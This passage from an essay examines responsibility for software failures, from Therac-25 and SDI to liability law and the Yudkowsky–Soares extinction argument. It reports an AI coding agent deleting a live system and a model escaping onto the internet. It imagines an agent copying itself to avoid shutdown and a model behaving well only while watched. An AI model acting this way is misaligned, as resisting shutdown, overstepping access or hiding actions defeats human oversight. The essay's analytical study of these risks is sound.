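The best-documented case of divided responsibility in those years was the Therac-25, a radiation machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Forester and Morrison used it as an example in their book. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died. Its software controlled the beam, but it was not an expert system, since it had no knowledge base and gave no advice.

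The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or fire a far stronger one at a metal target to produce X-rays. In two accidents at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it within about eight seconds. The software missed the correction while it was setting the magnets. The patient received the strong beam with no target in the way, and the console displayed only "Malfunction 54".

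In 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the accidents and found failures at every level. One programmer had written the software, partly by reusing code from earlier models. An earlier machine contained the same fault, but its hardware safety locks had kept it from hurting anyone. AECL left such locks out of the new model, and the company's safety analysis ignored design errors in software. When hospitals reported injuries, AECL insisted that an overdose was impossible. The operators had seen so many harmless error messages that they routinely pressed a key to continue.

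George Bray told the 1987 forum that families had sued everyone responsible, including the engineer who wrote the editing feature. Bray thought it reasonable to hold the makers of bad software liable, but he believed this bug arose from an interaction that would be very hard to eliminate. That difficulty excuses the programmer more than AECL, because nobody needed to foresee the particular bug to know that a beam able to kill should have a safeguard independent of the software. The parties settled the lawsuits, so no court ruled on how to divide the blame.

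### The responsibility gap

Philosophers later asked whether there might be cases where nobody is to blame. Andreas Matthias, writing about machines that learn, called this a responsibility gap in 2004. Trystan Goetze sets out the argument in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog. On the usual view, people are responsible for something only if they controlled the actions that caused it and could have known what they were doing. Nobody has that control if a program decides without anyone's approval, and nobody has that knowledge if its makers cannot predict its decisions. When hundreds of people have built and installed the program, each person's share of the blame may also be tiny.

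The antibiotic case meets these conditions only in part. A person wrote the faulty rule in plain words, and a doctor approved each dose. The gap is wider for systems that learn from data, since their makers may be unable to find any rule to correct. Blame can be hard to assign even with an ordinary program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Helen Nissenbaum's point that the programmer is typically at fault, but the user typically performs the act that causes the harm.

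The main reply is that somebody chose to use the computer. The people who oversee a system must accept responsibility for that choice, and they can revoke it. The encyclopedia attributes versions of this argument to John Ladd, James Moor and Arthur Kuflik. Ladd added that one person's responsibility does not cancel another's, so the hospital cannot excuse itself by blaming the vendor. Goetze is gentler, comparing makers and users to parents, who may not deserve blame for what a child does but should still apologize and put things right.

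Under this reply, someone always has to answer for the failure, but that person has not necessarily done wrong. A hospital that chose the program carefully may owe the patient an explanation, a correction and perhaps money, without deserving the blame that a careless hospital would. For this sort of reason, Nissenbaum wanted to keep accountability separate from the duty to compensate. She also favoured strict liability for software developers.

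Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, warn that companies can use the reply to shift blame to lower-level staff. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a defect, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a thirteen-hour outage. Amazon called it "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that no human could have prevented the failure, but by their own account narrower permissions would have prevented it. Their stronger complaint is that Amazon had never extended its rule requiring two people's approval to its AI agents. Whoever sets such a rule is better placed to answer for it than the engineer on duty.

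### Whether the doctor could have refused

In *Who will bear moral responsibility?*, a set of teaching cases, a doctor who takes a specialist's advice shares the responsibility with the specialist. When the same advice comes from an expert system, the suggested answer is that the doctor seems wholly responsible, as the only person actively involved. This is puzzling because the doctor has done the same thing in both cases, but the puzzle largely disappears once the people who built and installed the program count as involved.

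The Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven went to the other extreme and argued in 1998 that some users bear no moral responsibility at all. These users cannot check the system's claims, have good reason to think it reliable, and must decide quickly without outside help. He called them "epistemically enslaved" because they have to believe what the system reports, cannot justify their actions by their own reasoning, and so cannot answer for the result.

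Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, replied that most people depend on experts they cannot check, including the mechanics who fix their cars, and remain morally responsible. Rooksby also argued that users are not forced to believe a computer. An air-traffic controller may see a plane heading for a runway that the system reports as clear, and still act on the report because the system is usually right. Users can often choose what to do with the information as well. Van den Hoven had discussed French police who shot a driver dead because a computer wrongly listed the car as stolen. Rooksby answered that the police did not have to shoot, even if they had to believe the car was stolen.

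Rooksby's argument is the more convincing, but the police example is easier to judge than the doctor's. The computer gave the officers a fact and they decided how to respond, whereas the antibiotic program recommends the response itself. The doctor's best defence, which Rooksby allows, is that it was rational to defer to the program. That would be a good defence if the program had a strong record and nothing looked wrong, but a poor one if the patient's notes included a blood test showing kidney failure. Medsker and Virmani's conditions for real oversight suggest that the hospital, in return, owes the doctor the grounds for the advice, time to consider them, and the power to refuse it.

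### Liability law in 2026

European law is about to settle much of the question of whether software is a product or a service. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products placed on the market after that date, while those already on the market stay under the older rules. The deaf patient would have to prove that the program was defective and caused the injury, but not that the vendor was careless. If technical complexity made the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court could presume it, provided the patient showed that it was likely.

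The gentamicin rule suits such a claim because it systematically fails people with kidney disease. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* suggests that a medical AI system is arguably defective if it systematically fails an identifiable type of patient. An isolated wrong answer is harder to call a defect. In Britain such a claim would fall under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and the article notes that some jurisdictions may not count pure software as goods.

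Doctors and hospitals are still liable mainly for negligence. The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make negligence claims easier. According to *Robotics and AI into healthcare from the perspective of European regulation*, it would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Because the proposal created no new duties of care, patients lost less than the withdrawal suggests. *The proposed EU Directives for AI liability leave worrying gaps* had already warned that a patient harmed by an inscrutable system might be unable to show that anyone had breached a duty. According to *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, part of the difficulty is that a doctor can hardly recognize an error in a result that nobody can trace, and that the profession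 has no settled standard for using AI.

Responsibility is easier to assign when a company's own program advises a customer directly, as a Canadian ruling shows. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and the airline refused to pay. As Medsker and Virmani recount, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, held the company liable for all the information on its website, and awarded Moffatt C$812. The decision was about negligence, and no doctor or other professional stood between the advice and the person it harmed. In the antibiotic case, the vendor would argue that the doctor was responsible.

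## Their warning compared with later AI-risk arguments

The antibiotic program deafened a patient because people overestimated what it could do. Most of Forester and Morrison's warnings concern this kind of harm, and Thomas saw the risk of relying too heavily on computers, especially when they fail, as one theme of their book. Such harm becomes less likely if the machine improves or if people trust it less. A later AI-risk argument is that highly capable AI could do very great harm by pursuing goals its makers did not intend. In that case, improving the machine adds to the danger, and people can be harmed even if they judged its abilities correctly.

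### The "Star Wars" appendix

Forester and Morrison came closest to later AI-risk arguments in the appendix to their 1990 edition, "Autonomous Systems: the case of 'Star Wars'". "Star Wars" was the nickname for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which President Reagan announced in 1983 as a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. Students at Grinnell College in Iowa quote and paraphrase the appendix in their class answers, in the college's *An Algorithmic and Social Introduction to Computer Science (CSC-105 2000S)* (2000). Rebelsky (2000) says in *The CSC105 2000S Course Web* that the set text was the second edition, but a page number one student gives fits the shorter first edition better.

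A long-range missile soon releases several warheads along with decoys, so a defence that doesn't hit it within minutes of launch faces many targets instead of one. Forester and Morrison joked that some warheads would look like decoys, while some decoys would look like warheads pretending to be decoys. Sorting them out that quickly leaves little time for a person to decide anything.

Some of the students' objections are about reliability, such as false alarms and the bugs that every large program contains. These fit the thesis that computer systems are by nature unreliable, insecure and unpredictable, which Meyer copied from the book's dust jacket. But Forester and Morrison also asked whether anything other than a human being could understand "the realities involved in the deaths of millions". Better engineering would not answer that, because a computer could identify every missile correctly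 and still not understand what a death is. Although they put it as a question, it brings them closer to Weizenbaum than anything known from their journal article.

One student credited Morrison and Forester with predicting that SDI would survive only if it was scaled back. In 1991 the first President Bush did reduce its aim to stopping a limited attack, but the Soviet threat was fading by then, so the change doesn't show that the software was the obstacle.

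The students had been told to assume that the system worked, and two of them raised concerns other than reliability. One wondered whether an autonomous system would stay loyal, and another imagined machines becoming a new species that could take over the world. These fears broadly resemble later AI-risk arguments, but they appear to be the students' own.

A scenario about an expert system that sentences criminals comes closer to the idea of a wrong goal. In another of the Grinnell College exercises, a student reports Forester and Morrison's point that a computer's greater consistency would probably just mean more consistent bias. The program does harm without malfunctioning, because it applies bad rules perfectly. Unlike the machines in AI-risk arguments, it would not resist anyone who changed its rules.

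### Parnas's case against the software

David Parnas, a leading software engineer, had made the engineering case against SDI in 1985, when he resigned from an official panel on the project's computing and explained why in a series of short essays. He argued that the software would have to recognize targets its designers had never seen and that the enemy would deliberately disguise. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions without a nuclear war. Other military software becomes dependable because programmers repair it after it fails in use, but the battle SDI was meant for would be over before they could find the fault.

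The program would also be enormous. *Star Wars*, an essay on the professional duties of computer scientists, quotes a 1985 report in *Science* that SDI might need 100 million lines of error-free code. Even one fault per ten thousand lines, a very good rate, would leave ten thousand faults. Parnas did not think AI would help. Rules taken from human experts tend to be incomplete and inconsistent, and developers improve them by trial and error, which was not an option for SDI.

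In an October 1985 debate at MIT, later the subject of a teaching module by Bowyer (2002), Parnas and Weizenbaum argued against two defenders of SDI, Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz. Cohen's side replied that SDI did not need one giant program because battle stations could work largely on their own. A fault in one would then not disable the rest, and engineers could test each separately. This answers the problem of size well but the problem of unknown targets less well. If every station relies on the same wrong assumption about decoys, they will all fail together, as the aircraft displays with a shared design fault did.

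Parnas argued that no government could know beforehand whether the shield would work, so none would dare give up its own missiles. He did not claim that the shield was certain to fail. Forester and Morrison reason the same way when they demand evidence before life-critical use. Their question about the deaths of millions is different because no amount of testing would settle it.

### The AI-risk argument, premise by premise

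Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, made the best-known recent AI-risk argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. Their argument has roughly six steps, and Forester and Morrison's known position is more relevant to some than to others.

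1. Companies can build a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people at nearly every mental task. Forester and Morrison leave this untouched. A charge of hype is about promises, and a promise can be premature without being impossible.
2. Developers grow such systems instead of writing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system will do in a new situation. Forester and Morrison would accept the unpredictability, but for a different reason: they thought even handwritten programs too complex to predict.
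3. A system that learns to succeed at long, difficult tasks will pursue goals persistently and find ways round obstacles. Nothing in their position bears on this. An expert system stops when it runs out of rules.
4. Those goals will not be the ones its makers wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply none. Forester and Morrison accept part of this, since they warned that a program can match its specification and still fail in situations the specification left out. But they expected an error in such a case, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a rival aim.
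5. A superintelligence with other goals would take the resources people need to live, and would win any conflict over them. The unreliability argument counts against this, because a machine that often fails would struggle to defeat anyone.
6. Nobody gets a second attempt. Safety methods have to work the first time on a machine that could kill everyone, and tests on weaker machines may not carry over. Forester and Morrison's view of testing supports this most strongly, and Parnas had said much the same about SDI.

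Their disagreement over whether the machine would win depends on how well it can correct itself. Suppose that overpowering humanity took 100 steps and the machine got each one right 99 per cent of the time. If any mistake ruined the plan, it would succeed with probability

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

If it caught and repaired nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand would go uncorrected, and the probability would rise to

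0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

The unreliability argument is therefore much less reassuring about a machine that checks its own work, as AI systems now do when they prove theorems. But a failed step in a takeover, unlike a failed proof, might do damage and alert an opponent.

The comparison with evolution is the most disputed part of the case. Developers can test a model, see what it does and train it again, whereas evolution is a process without foresight or any means of inspecting its products. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that testing and retraining correct only the behaviour developers observe, and that a capable system could behave well while it was being watched. The comparison therefore shows how a system's goals can come to differ from those its developers intended, but does not prove that they must.

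I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, was more hopeful. In 1965 he described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called it the last invention people would need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought such a machine might work out ethics for itself, which would mean that greater ability tends to correct bad goals.

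Yudkowsky and Soares deny this because understanding what people value is different from caring about it, just as a swindler may understand honesty very well without being honest. Good lost confidence too. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but according to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), he wrote in 1998 that "survival" should perhaps be "extinction".

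### One machine, both dangers

The two fears can apply to the same machine. Suppose a company gives an AI agent control of its computer network and tells it to keep every service running. The agent writes good code, finds security holes before intruders do, and handles 999 of every 1,000 unusual requests correctly. The remaining request is an order from the staff to shut the agent down for repairs. The agent treats this as another outage and copies itself to another machine to keep running, as it has always done during outages.

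The mistake is an example of brittleness, since the makers did not foresee that the order would conflict with the goal they had set. But it is serious only because the agent is skilled. A less skilled agent would have misread the order in the same way and shut down when someone unplugged it.

A more capable program can thus make mistakes less often but do more harm in total. If a program goes wrong once in 100 tasks and each mistake costs $1,000, the average cost is $10 a task. If its successor goes wrong once in 10,000 tasks but controls enough to do $1 million of damage each time, the average is $100. This can happen without the lasting, hidden aims that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. The staff in the example can still find the copy, work out what happened and retrain the agent.

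### Today's critics of AI hype

Roger Clarke, an Australian information-systems consultant, has written about both expert systems and current AI. Clarke (1988), in *Knowledge-Based Expert Systems*, distinguished programs that advised a responsible person from the few that acted on the world directly, and wanted different design standards for each. Clarke (2025), in *How to Avoid a 'Robot Apocalypse'*, an essay revised in January 2026, sets aside "the more fanciful prophecies of doom" but warns that errors do more harm as people delegate more to AI. His views closely resemble Forester and Morrison's, but this is not evidence that they influenced him.

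Clarke's main concern is that nobody can investigate a neural network's errors. The Australian government's "Robodebt" scheme wrongly demanded money back from welfare recipients. The case took years to reach a senior court, but the scheme's faulty logic could be exposed because programmers had written the software in a conventional language. A neural network has no such logic to examine. The most anyone could tell a rejected applicant is what the network's numbers were that day. Clarke agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody can read a trained system's reasons, but fears unjust decisions rather than the extinction they warn of.

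Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with the extinction argument more directly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which changed society greatly but over decades. Methods may improve quickly, but organizations adopt them slowly, especially where mistakes can kill people. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a clever machine can do great harm only if it gets control of something important. They expect people to demand that it perform well on lesser tasks before giving it that control.

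This resembles Forester and Morrison's demand for evidence, except that Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to demand it on their own. One of their examples is evidence against this expectation. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, that had done well in its maker's tests. When researchers later checked it in practice, it missed two-thirds of cases. Their earlier book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) helps explain such purchases. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics site, they describe a "halo effect" in which buyers see AI beat a champion at chess or Go and don't ask whether it can do the job they need done.

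Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, are harsher. In *The AI Con* (2025) they treat "AI" as a marketing term and predictions of doom as another form of hype, because both make the product sound powerful. When someone on a 2018 panel called for slower research, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected that people were dying in cars and hospitals while Seattle debated fine points. Bender and Hanna reply, in a passage Ethics Unwrapped quotes, that the years since have brought no miraculous improvement in road safety or health. In 1987 William Brown had defended the emergency-room adviser with much the same argument as Etzioni's.

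That was a fair test of Etzioni's urgency, but its results are becoming less favourable to them. The driverless-taxi company Waymo reports far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same cities. Their claim that talk of doom is advertising also fits some company executives better than it fits Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to stop the product from being built.

Richard Susskind, a British writer on technology and the professions, accuses doubters like these of "technological myopia", meaning that they judge a technology's future by the faults of its current version. The criticism applies less to Forester and Morrison, who wanted to ban life-critical uses only until computers became far more reliable.

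People who accept the AI-risk argument have a more serious complaint, which is that sceptics who wait for proof that a system is dangerous may get it from one that is already too capable to stop. If a company paused training because a research model had got onto the internet without permission, Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call this ordinary safety engineering, since the company found the problem and stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the company stopped only because it found the problem, and that a more capable model might hide what it had done.
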